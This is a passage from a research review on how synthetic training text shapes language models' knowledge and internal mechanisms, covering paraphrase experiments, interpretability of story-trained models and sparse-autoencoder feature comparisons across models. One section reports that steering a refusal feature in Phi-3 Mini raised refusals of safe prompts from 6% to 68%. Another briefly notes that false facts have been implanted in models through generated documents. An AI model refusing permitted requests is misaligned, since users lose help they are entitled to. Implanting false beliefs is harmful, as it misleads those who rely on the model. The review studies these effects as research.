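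This helps reconcile earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains from paraphrase with a batch size of 96, while an experiment by Chang and others with a batch size of 2,048 found that paraphrase made factual learning worse. I think the celebrity effect may also contribute to the smaller gains in pretrained models, which have already been trained on many varied accounts of other people and things.

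Auxiliary views still helped with large batches. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model after Lee and colleagues resumed its original pretraining run with a batch size of 1,024.

| Inserted text | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the insertions) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
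| Paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The views contained the exact target phrases less often than the originals or paraphrases did, yet the model trained only on the views chose the right answer more often. Phrase counts would therefore have predicted the wrong ranking. That model was, however, worse at completing factual statements with the original phrase. The generator's quality had little effect. Views from eleven generator configurations produced similar accuracy, which did not correlate with the generator's size.

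Lee and colleagues also compared the models' MLP weights before and after training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on auxiliary views changed the middle and final layers more than training on repeated originals did, and changed layers 16 to 24 less. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such pattern. These measurements suggest that the form of the text affects where a model stores new knowledge, but they don't identify a mechanism. Position probes like those of Allen-Zhu and Li would be needed to show whether the facts had moved to different tokens.

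Developers report mixed results from training on rephrased text. *Kimi K2* (2025) is the technical report on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. According to an online summary of it, also titled *kimi K2*, training on ten rephrasings gave 28.9% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 23.8% for repeated passes over the originals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the continued pretraining of a larger model, Alice AI LLM 235B, with rewritten factual pages as 5–10% of the tokens. Longer runs didn't bring the expected gains on factual benchmarks and sometimes scored below shorter ones. When the developers rewrote a wider range of pages, the score on one benchmark rose by about 3 points in a short run. These benchmark scores don't measure the models' internal representations.

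### A worked example

Suppose that a relation averages 3,000 co-occurrences in a corpus of web text. These counts are invented, but the thresholds are those of Merullo and colleagues. A generator that writes from scratch might reduce the average to 300, as the theory of lost tails would predict for less common subjects. If a developer instead rephrases every document ten times and trains on all the rewrites, the average could rise to 30,000.

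| Training text | Average count | OLMo-7B (1,000) | GPT-J (2,000) | OLMo-1B (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3,000 | Above | Above | Below |
| Generated from scratch | 300 | Below | Below | Below |
| Ten rephrasings, each a full mention | 30,000 | Above | Above | Above |

On these numbers, a model like OLMo-7B should have a good LRE for the relation after training on web text or rephrased text, but probably not after training on text generated from scratch. A model like OLMo-1B should have one only after training on the rephrased text.

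The last row assumes that ten paraphrases count as ten independent mentions. Suppose instead that the first version of a document counts as one mention and each of the other nine as a fraction $w$. A relation with $n$ original co-occurrences then has an effective count of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n(1+9w).$$

For the relation with 3,000 co-occurrences, $w$ needs to be only about 0.04 to pass OLMo-1B's threshold. A rarer relation, with 300 co-occurrences in the web text, needs a $w$ of about 0.26 to pass OLMo-7B's threshold and 0.63 to pass GPT-J's. It can't pass OLMo-1B's at all, because even if all ten mentions counted fully, it would reach only 3,000. How much a paraphrase counts therefore matters most for relations that are already fairly rare.

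The calculation also assumes that the corpus grows tenfold. If the developer keeps the number of training tokens fixed, ten versions of each page leave room for only a tenth as many pages. Relations on the selected pages are then mentioned more often, and others disappear. Pleias's SYNTH is an extreme case, with about 1.4 million tokens for each of its Wikipedia source articles. It may repeat the facts in those articles far more often than ordinary web text does, and omit many facts that aren't in them.

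### How much a paraphrase counts

The value of $w$ probably depends on what the model is meant to learn. The best measurements are of how well models memorise wording. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They tested how well the model's loss distinguished these sequences from new ones, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 with a single copy of a sequence and 0.90 with ten exact copies. With four tokens changed in each of the ten copies, it was still 0.87, but with 32 changed it fell to 0.68.

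In a later version of the work, published in *Nature Communications*, Shilov and de Montjoye report that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They describe memorisation as mostly syntactic, depending more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* puts this contribution at 60–80% for text with a tenth of its content modified. A thorough paraphrase shares much less wording with its source, so it should contribute less.

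Paraphrases can help a model answer questions more than exact copies do. In the biography experiments, models gained less usable knowledge from hundreds of passes over one version than from five shuffled versions. But the benefit of each added paraphrase may shrink quickly. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on up to five paraphrases of each fact about a set of companies, and accuracy began to level off at around three. If LREs behave the same way, the later rewrites in a set of ten would add much less than the early ones, and a constant $w$ would overstate the later rewrites' value.

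None of these experiments measured LREs, so we can't take the value for the example from them. For relations only a little below a threshold, the uncertainty probably doesn't matter, since even a small benefit from each paraphrase would be enough to reach it. For rarer relations, I don't think the evidence supports a prediction. Ten rewrites of a page by one generator also share the page's errors and omissions, and may add the generator's own, whereas ten independent writers are less likely to make the same mistake. A model might form a working LRE from such text and use it to retrieve false facts. Researchers have already implanted false facts in models with generated documents.

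## Interpretability studies of models trained mainly on generated text

Researchers have studied the internals of several models trained mostly on generated text, though seldom to learn about synthetic data. Most of these models write children's stories, and they suit interpretability work because they produce coherent English with very few parameters. If a familiar mechanism appears in one of them, human-written pretraining text isn't necessary for it. A missing or altered mechanism is harder to explain, because these models differ from other language models in more than their training data.

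### Heads and neurons in TinyStories models

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) introduced the best-known corpus of this kind, a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Eldan and Li trained models with about 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories and examined the internals of two small models.

One of Eldan and Li's models had a single layer with 16 attention heads. They plotted where each head attended in a passage about two children, Lucy and Tom, who look for a banana in a park. Several heads attended a fixed number of tokens back, each a different number. Where other heads attended depended on the content. In one head, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in a third most words attended to the children's names. Eldan and Li suggest that the fixed-distance heads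 help to predict words such as "the" and "and", which depend on nearby words, while predicting a name or an object usually requires information from further back.

Heads that attend to the previous token are known from web-trained models and form half of the induction circuit. A single-layer model can't contain the other half, but scores suggest that deeper models may. Eldan and Li also trained models to write stories that follow instructions, and GPT-4 graded how well the stories followed them. At a width of 768, the average grade was 5.81 out of 10 with one layer, 7.97 with two and 8.44 with four. The jump at two layers is compatible with the formation of induction heads, but a second layer also makes many other computations possible, and the grades don't show which one caused the improvement.

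The other model had 1 million parameters. Eldan and Li ran 20 stories through it, about 8,000 tokens, and listed the tokens that activated individual neurons most strongly. They looked at the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer, an essentially arbitrary choice. One responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other to words for the action. A neuron in an earlier layer responded only to adjectives, and the neuron with the largest activations seemed to respond when the main character first appeared. When they did the same with two neurons of GPT2-XL, a web-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, neither had an apparent role.

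Eldan and Li offer this as preliminary evidence that small models trained on TinyStories are easier to interpret. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the text, because GPT2-XL is about 1,500 times larger. The text might well matter, since a corpus with fewer things to represent should reduce superposition and leave more neurons with a single role. The test stories also favour the small model, because they cover everything it was trained to write about but only a small part of what GPT2-XL learned. A GPT2-XL neuron that detects legal citations would look meaningless on a story about a frog. Comparing the small model with a web-trained model of 1 million parameters could settle this.

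Researchers still use TinyStories, and they acknowledge that it limits what they can find. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) predicts that models trained on it will form simple circuits, such as the one for indirect object identification, but no highly intricate ones. That circuit lets a model complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lists among its limitations its use of TinyStories and of models with only five layers and a width of 256.

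### Traces of the generator in SimpleStories models

TinyStories is very formulaic, and 59% of its stories contain the phrase "once upon a time". *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) describes a more varied replacement. GPT-4o-mini wrote 2 million English stories from prompts that specified a theme, topic, style and narrative feature, along with the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in these stories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of them.

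To see whether the difference appeared in the weights, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 8 million parameters on each corpus. They used bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input. An ordinary MLP instead applies a nonlinear function between its weight matrices, which makes it hard to work out an input's effect from the weights alone. With a bilinear MLP, one can calculate from the weights how strongly each input token promotes each output token, if attention is ignored. This gives a table of about 10 million entries, and Finke and colleagues sorted the 10,000 largest into types.

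In both models, many of these entries joined pieces of a word that the tokenizer had split, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model had more entries that joined whole words. Its strongest entry ran from the start-of-story marker to "once", and the entry from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Another 6–10% of its large entries involved stray characters such as "€", which probably got into the corpus through encoding errors.

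Some of the model's largest weights therefore reflected its teachers' most common opening and a data-processing mistake. This directly supports the prediction that students learn structure specific to the generator's habits. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to changing only the data. Finke and colleagues compared only one model per corpus, so they had no seed baseline, but random variation is unlikely to explain large weights on stray characters. The bigger limitation is that both corpora are synthetic. People also begin children's stories with "once upon a time", if less often, and web text also has encoding errors, so the comparison doesn't show how either model differs from one trained on human stories. It also provides no evidence about induction heads, because the calculation leaves out attention.

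The models' activations also contained information about the prompts used to generate the stories. The models received only the finished stories, without the prompts, and Finke and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover the theme, topic, style and narrative feature from the activations. The probe applied a linear classifier to a weighted combination of the activations across a story. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini classified the stories from a list of possible labels. It picked the right topic, out of 48, for 49% of stories, and the right style for 14.5%. The probes did markedly better on every model except the smallest, which had 1.25 million parameters.

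That comparison favors the probes, which were trained on about 250,000 labelled stories, while GPT-4o-mini was given no examples. In a more informative check, Finke and colleagues replaced all of a model's weights with random ones and refitted the probes, which then reached only about 40% of their original accuracy. Probes can evidently extract a good deal of information from the words themselves, but training the model added much more.

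The result fits the theoretical argument that a student model's best prediction depends on which prompt probably produced the text so far. Knowing that a story is supposed to be about pirates makes its next word easier to predict, and the trained models do contain this sort of information, whether or not they use it. But representing pirates would be just as useful for predicting human stories, and Finke and colleagues didn't probe a web-trained model for comparison.

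### Steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini

Microsoft's phi models are general-purpose assistants, so they are much closer than a story generator to the models that auditors care about. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied one of them, Phi-3 Mini, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, and repeated part of the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They don't state how much of Phi-3 Mini's training text was synthetic. Microsoft's figure of about 40% is for phi-4, a later model, so there is no good basis for assuming that Phi-3 Mini was trained mainly on synthetic text.

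O'Brien and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini's activations after its sixth layer. To find features connected with refusal, they asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which numbered fewer than 100. They then clamped features from this set, holding their activations at a fixed high value, and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. They identified five that increased refusal and used the most effective one for their main experiments.

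The table gives results for both models, each with its own autoencoder. Wild Guard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them written to mislead the model. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Model and clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
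| Phi-3 Mini, 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |

Steering raised refusals in both models and made both worse at unrelated tasks. The clamp values aren't on a common scale, so the effect sizes can't be compared directly. Phi-3 Mini didn't refuse any benchmark questions but answered more of them wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

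Clamping a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature. It also led Phi-3 Mini to output the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering, not from refusal in particular. It also occurs in Llama, so Phi-3 Mini's training data isn't needed to explain it.

The method and its side effects both transferred to Phi-3 Mini. Part of the finding transferred too, in the functional sense that each model has a feature that increases refusal when amplified. But this is weak evidence about pretraining on synthetic text, because developers teach refusal largely through safety training after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues chose Phi-3 Mini partly because it had undergone a lot of safety training. Two models could have similar refusal features because their safety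 training was similar, even if their pretraining data differed. Refusal is also among the easier behaviours to steer. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who had already strengthened and weakened it in a range of models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar case study in the Qwen3 family.

A general model pretrained on no human text would be a much better case to study. A model trained only on Pleias's SYNTH would qualify, and because SYNTH covers encyclopedic subjects, researchers could look for features and factual relations that children's stories don't contain. None of the studies described here examined such a model. Prefix matching would be an easy first test, since it needs only the finished weights and some random tokens.

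### Shortcuts and circuits in TinySQL models

Generated data can also teach a model a mechanism that works only because of how the data was made. Harrasse, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, found such a mechanism in models that translate English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program produced most of the examples by filling in templates. The simplest queries select columns from a table, and harder levels add sorting, then aggregation (such as counts and averages), filters, and joins between tables.

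Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models on this data: a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, a Qwen2.5 model with about 500 million, and a Llama 3.2 model with about 1 billion. Only the TinyStories model was pretrained entirely on synthetic data. Results from the other two are mostly about how fine-tuning changes a general model.

A typical prompt at the simplest level asks for the type and date from the orders table and supplies the table's definition. The right answer is "SELECT type, date FROM orders". Each name appears in both the request and the definition, so the model could read it from either. After fine-tuning, the TinyStories model got 98.8% of these queries exactly right. To find out which source it used, Harrasse and colleagues changed a name in one place but not the other. The model took the table's name from the definition and the column names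 from the request.

That shortcut works because the templates copy column names exactly into the requests. If a user asked for "earnings" from a table with a column called "salary", a model that copied from the request would query a column that doesn't exist. More test queries from the same templates would not have exposed the problem. Harrasse and colleagues responded by generating new versions of the data in which synonyms replace 80% of the table names and half of the column names in the requests. The TinyStories model's accuracy on the simplest level was then 93.0%.

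They looked for circuits in models trained on the synonym versions, using edge attribution patching. This is a fast approximation to activation patching. For a connection $E$ between two components, it estimates the effect of replacing the value $e_c$, which the connection carries on the original prompt, with the value $e_d$ from a prompt in which one name has changed:

$$\Delta_E L=(e_d-e_c)\cdot\nabla_e L(x_c).$$

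Here $L$ measures the model's performance on the original prompt $x_c$, and the gradient $\nabla_e L$ indicates how sensitive $L$ is to the value on that connection. Harrasse and colleagues kept the connections that consistently ranked near the top across 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs. They then switched off every attention head that wasn't on one of these connections.

In the TinyStories model trained on the simplest level, 14 of the 32 heads were enough for 85.4% accuracy. The version trained on aggregation needed 18 heads to reach 78.3% on aggregation queries. Both circuits are large compared with the two-head induction circuit. In the Qwen and Llama models, the important connections often ran through MLP blocks, and the few heads selected recovered only 5–10%. Reasonable accuracy required keeping whole layers, which does little to isolate a circuit.

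Harrasse and colleagues also derived circuits from sparse autoencoders and report that these consistently overlap with the first set more than random circuits do, but their figures include an exception. In the first layer, the overlap exceeded chance in three of four comparisons, the clearest being 87.5% against 52.6%. In the fourth, it was 70%, against 74.9% for random circuits. The patching circuit in that comparison contained 12 of the layer's 16 heads, so almost any selection of heads would have overlapped heavily with it.

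In the autoencoder analysis, heads 1, 8 and 10 of the first layer were among the four most important for processing table names, whether the TinyStories model had been fine-tuned on simple, sorted or aggregated queries. In the second layer, the most important head changed from 13 to 6 with aggregation. All the versions started from the same TinyStories model, so the stable heads may have formed while it was learning to write stories. If so, a model trained on text that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote can form heads for handling names that it later reuses in other tasks. But these rankings come from the fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning on 76,500 similar examples could have given the same heads this role each time.

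### Looking for familiar mechanisms

Most of these researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Eldan and Li used methods from earlier studies of other language models to sort attention heads into types. O'Brien and colleagues began with a refusal, and Harrasse and colleagues began with the names that a correct query must contain. Such searches can confirm that a known mechanism exists in a new model, but they would probably miss one found only in models trained on generated text. Finke and colleagues instead began with the largest weights, regardless of their function, and so came across the opening formula and the stray characters.

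Parameter decomposition also doesn't require a target. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies it to a model trained on the Pile, splitting each weight matrix into simple parts that read from one direction and write to another. The model's 24 matrices yielded 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use.

This model is close in design to a TinyStories model that Finke and colleagues used in their evaluations. Both have four layers and a width of 768, and their parameter counts are 67 and 68 million, though the Pile model has 6 attention heads per layer and the TinyStories model has 12. Running the same decomposition on the TinyStories model would show whether it uses fewer parts and whether any of them handle patterns specific to the generator's writing. A lower count could reflect the narrower subject matter of children's stories rather than the use of generated text.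 Separating the two explanations would require a third model, trained on stories that people wrote for children of the same age.

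## Comparisons of independently trained models

Any comparison of models trained on human text with models trained on synthetic text needs a seed baseline, which is how much two models differ when only their random seed changes. This baseline depends on what one compares.

### Heads across seeds, sizes and training

Trott measured previous-token attention in Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine seeds of each. He ran sentences from ten English stories through every model at 16 checkpoints and scored each head by the average weight it gave to the preceding token. Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in the best head's score. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores, which is consistent with Chen and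 colleagues' finding that induction heads formed late in the smallest Pythia.

Over the course of training, the scores of two seeds of the same architecture correlated at 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate strongly. Around the time the heads form, Pythia's public checkpoints are at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 updates, so a shift in timing of less than a factor of two is hard to detect. Even the twofold delay that the quantization model predicts for a corpus with half as many opportunities to copy would be barely visible.

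The location of the heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. A shift from layer 3 to layer 4 between a model trained on human text and one trained on synthetic text would therefore not be evidence that the text caused it. Trott looked only at where heads attend, so his results don't show how much their effect on the output varies.

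Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four simple tasks. In one, the indirect-object task, the model had to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, the model had to give the last two digits of the year a war ended, which must be later than the year it began. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

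In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the indirect-object task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Some heads later stopped performing their function, but the model still did the task just as well. Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same even when different heads carried it out. The algorithm also tended to be similar in small and large models, though the larger models' circuits had more components.

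Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a word that has already appeared, had opposite effects on the same task in two model families. In the original study of the indirect-object circuit, on GPT-2, these heads hurt performance because they suppressed the correct name, whereas in the Pythia models they helped because they suppressed the incorrect one. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training text and in much else, so the cause is unclear. Since both were trained on human text, finding the same reversal in a synthetically trained model would not by itself show that synthetic data caused it.

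All the Pythia models learned from the same corpus, so Trott and Tigges and colleagues found consistency across seeds, sizes and lengths of training but did not test it across different training data. The shared text may be one reason for the consistency.

### Instability in sparse autoencoders

Features are harder to compare than heads, because researchers find them by training a second network, which has its own random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. It also cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, in which the unstable features, those that varied between seeds, contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and clustered in small subspaces that did recur. Two SAEs may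 therefore find the same subspace but divide it into features differently.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For each feature, an SAE has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it back. The researchers paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

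With the BatchTopK SAE design, only 2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. With the older ReLU design, the figures were 28% and 47%. Reconstruction was close to the reference with far fewer tokens, so a good reconstruction score is a poor predictor of whether individual features would reappear in another run. Some of the weaker pairs hardly matched. For example, a feature automatically labeled as medical terms was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

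Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would presumably match less well. A researcher who fitted one SAE to a human-text model and another to a synthetic-text model could therefore find that most features had no close match, even if the two models were identical.

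### Matching features between models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features in two models are arranged in similar ways, even if the features themselves differ. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activations correlated with it most. They then compared the geometry of the two sets of decoder directions using SVCCA, which keeps the main directions of variation in each set and finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best across the two. A score of 1 would mean the sets match perfectly after a suitable linear transformation.

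Middle layers matched best. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Groups of features with related meanings often matched well too. In two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Between two generations of Gemma, features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not statistically significant.

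These scores cover a small, favourable selection of feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained. The method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, so most comparisons were between models in the same family from one developer. The results show that some features have counterparts in similar positions, but they don't establish whether the other 80% differ because of the models or because of the SAEs.

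*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements that help separate the two. It uses four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3 (Alibaba), Llama 3.2 (Meta), OLMo 2 (Ai2) and Gemma 3 (Google). The table gives the median correlation between matched features on the same stretches of text. In the first three rows, each feature was matched with whichever feature correlated with it best.

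| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Single activation coordinates of two different models | 0.14 |
| Separate SAEs on two different models | 0.45 |
| Separate SAEs with different seeds on one Qwen3 model | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE on different models, each model choosing its own active features | 0.79 |

The third row compares a model with itself, so its shortfall from 1 comes entirely from the SAEs. Matching separate SAEs across models therefore shouldn't be expected to score above about 0.77, however similar the models are. The drop from 0.77 to 0.45 could reflect real differences between models, but the 0.77 baseline comes from a single pair of SAEs. The table also has no row for two language models that differ only in their seed, which would show how much of the drop is unrelated to developers, designs or data.

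### One dictionary for four models

The last row of the table comes from a method that avoids matching. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 entries for all four models at once. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into values for the entries, and its own decoder, which turns those values back into activations. Each entry has a different direction in each model but is supposed to represent the same feature in all of them.

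The models split text into tokens differently. One may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". The training procedure therefore extends each model's span of tokens until all four spans cover the same text, and uses the activation at the last token of each. For 93% of positions, one token per model was enough. The training data were 3.9 million such positions from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

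At each position, only 128 entries may be active. Let $a_m$ be the list of non-negative values that model $m$'s encoder produces. Half of the time, all four models choose the active entries together:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4}\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right).$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ prevents a model with large activations from dominating the choice. The other half of the time, one randomly selected model chooses alone, so that the dictionary will also work when a researcher has only one model to study. Apart from a small term that revives unused entries, the loss is

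$$\mathcal{L}=\frac14\sum_{m}E(x_m,\hat x_m)+\frac1{12}\sum_{m\neq m'}E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'}),$$

where $E$ is the squared error relative to the size of the activation. The first sum covers each model's reconstruction of its own activations $x_m$. The second covers the twelve ways of reconstructing one model's activations from another model's values.

When each model chose its own entries, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately for each model. The drop was smallest for Llama and largest for Gemma. The median correlation between models was 0.79, which is 1.8 times that of separate SAEs matched afterwards on the same text. At a typical position, all four models had 59 of their 128 chosen entries in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

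### Agreement that the training creates

Some of this agreement follows from the loss, which directly rewards it. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this for two of their three tests of agreement, the choice of entries and the correlation of those entries' values. Measuring agreement only on jointly selected entries can be misleading, as their results for SPARC show. They trained this earlier shared-dictionary method on the same data. Its median correlation was 0.94 when the active entries were selected jointly across all four models, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90, but fell to zero when entries were selected separately for each model. Joint selection had used only about 7,600 entries, and the models still agreed fairly well on these under separate selection. They disagreed on the rest of the dictionary, which the 0.94 didn't cover because joint selection had left it unused.

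In an earlier version of the setup, removing the second sum from SharedSAE's loss, which explicitly rewards agreement between models, lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. It also halved the overlap between the texts that activate an entry most strongly in different models, but barely changed each model's own reconstruction. So the reward accounts for some of the correlation but not most of it. The remaining 0.70 still includes the effect of choosing entries together, which makes the same entries active in every model.

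The training changes only the encoders and decoders, so it can't add information to the language models. Each entry in an encoder works much like a linear probe, except that what it detects also depends on the other models. If an entry responds to the same new passages in all four models, each model must contain the relevant information in a form that a nearly linear readout can extract. Responses stayed similar across models on text from outside the training corpus, with a median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia.

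A plain linear map from one model's activations to another's, which doesn't use a shared dictionary, predicted 61% of the variance on average, compared with 73% for a version of SharedSAE. The models evidently encode much of the same information, though any two competent models would have to encode the current word and its grammatical role.

The dictionary is much weaker evidence that the models have few features of their own. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 entries seemed to belong to a single model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did. Many of the others turned out to be shared, and most of the rest were too rare to classify. Small samples can therefore make shared features look specific to one model. After a check of the raw encoder values, only 24 entries responded in one model alone, 21 of them in Gemma. But a dictionary with limited space, trained to reconstruct four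 models, has little room for an entry that helps only one. Features specific to Qwen3 may be part of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain.

A measure of total variance can also miss rare features. Ognev and colleagues note that their scores average over tokens and so give little weight to rare tokens, where synthetic training should make the most difference.

### Shared meanings and different uses

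Ognev and colleagues tested whether the entries mean the same thing in each model by having 90 of them labeled separately for each model, based on the passages that activated them most strongly. For 88 entries, all four labels named the same concept. They had picked most of the 90 partly because the entries' values correlated well across models, so the result doesn't represent the whole dictionary. In a broader sample of 100 entries, a single shared label was clear enough to pass their quality threshold in only 10.6% of tests. Labels for separate SAEs did no better, passing in 4.1% to 10.2% of tests, so sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to cause the low pass rate.

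Similar meanings didn't guarantee similar effects on the output. For each of 280 entries, Ognev and colleagues added the entry's direction to a model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched entries. Token overlap understates the similarity, since models can promote different words for the same concept. An entry for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

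They also tried steering the models' writing with 12 of the entries. Steering at moderate strength raised the share of texts containing the target concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Random directions of the same size changed that share by at most 4 points. Entries for topics such as geology worked across models, but entries that detect particular tokens, such as month names, did not work in any model. The entries are therefore reasonable evidence that different models represent the same properties, but weaker evidence that the models use those properties in the same way, so the agreement is mostly about features rather than circuits.

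### Attaching further models

Ognev and colleagues next froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to build it, training only each new model's encoder and decoder. Half of the time, the new model determined which entries were active for a passage, and otherwise the original models did. The researchers first rebuilt the dictionary four times, each time leaving out one of the four original models and attaching it afterwards. They then attached three other models to the full dictionary.

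| Attached model | Relation to the original four | Variance explained, relative to the model's own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn | Left out of the dictionary's training | 97.9% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Newer Qwen in which three quarters of the blocks use a different kind of attention | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned version of an original model | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Model from another developer, Tencent | 101.0% |

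Newly attached models seem mostly to use the old entries for the same purposes as the original models, though in principle a model could be reconstructed well by using those entries for new purposes. For the attached models whose correlations Ognev and colleagues report, the median correlation with the original models was about 0.785, the same as among the original four.

This is the best evidence here that independently trained models share features, because the dictionary was fixed before the new model was added. When Ognev and colleagues kept the original encoder and decoder and fitted only linear maps between Gemma's activations and those of a model in the dictionary, the result explained 69% as much variance as Gemma's own SAE. Training a new encoder and decoder raised this to 98% and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. An auditor could therefore keep the labels with little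 computation, but would have to refit the directions. The same procedure could be used to test a synthetically trained model.

### Competing explanations of the agreement

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one explanation of these results. If larger and better-trained models converge because they all describe the same world, a model trained on synthetic text should converge with them, provided the text describes the world well enough. Ognev and colleagues state the hypothesis more cautiously, saying that models trained on *similar data* may learn related representations. That version doesn't cover a model trained on very different data.

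They also note that the extent of the convergence is disputed, citing *Back into Plato's Cave* by Koepke and colleagues (2026), which examines convergence between models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. Usama and Chang's *Convergence without Understanding* (2026) concerns language models that agree in their representations but disagree in their reasoning. This resembles what Ognev and colleagues found when they intervened on their own models, where the same entry often had the same meaning but a different effect. That would mean a catalogue of features could carry over to a new model while the circuits that use those features did not. Trott suggests that the closer agreement he found between the larger Pythia models may fit the hypothesis, but those models were all trained on the same corpus.

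A simpler explanation is that all these models learned from much the same human writing. Their developers all had access to the same public web, so their corpora probably overlap heavily. The SharedSAE experiments don't rule this out, because they vary the developer, tokenizer, architecture and data together without measuring how much the data differ.

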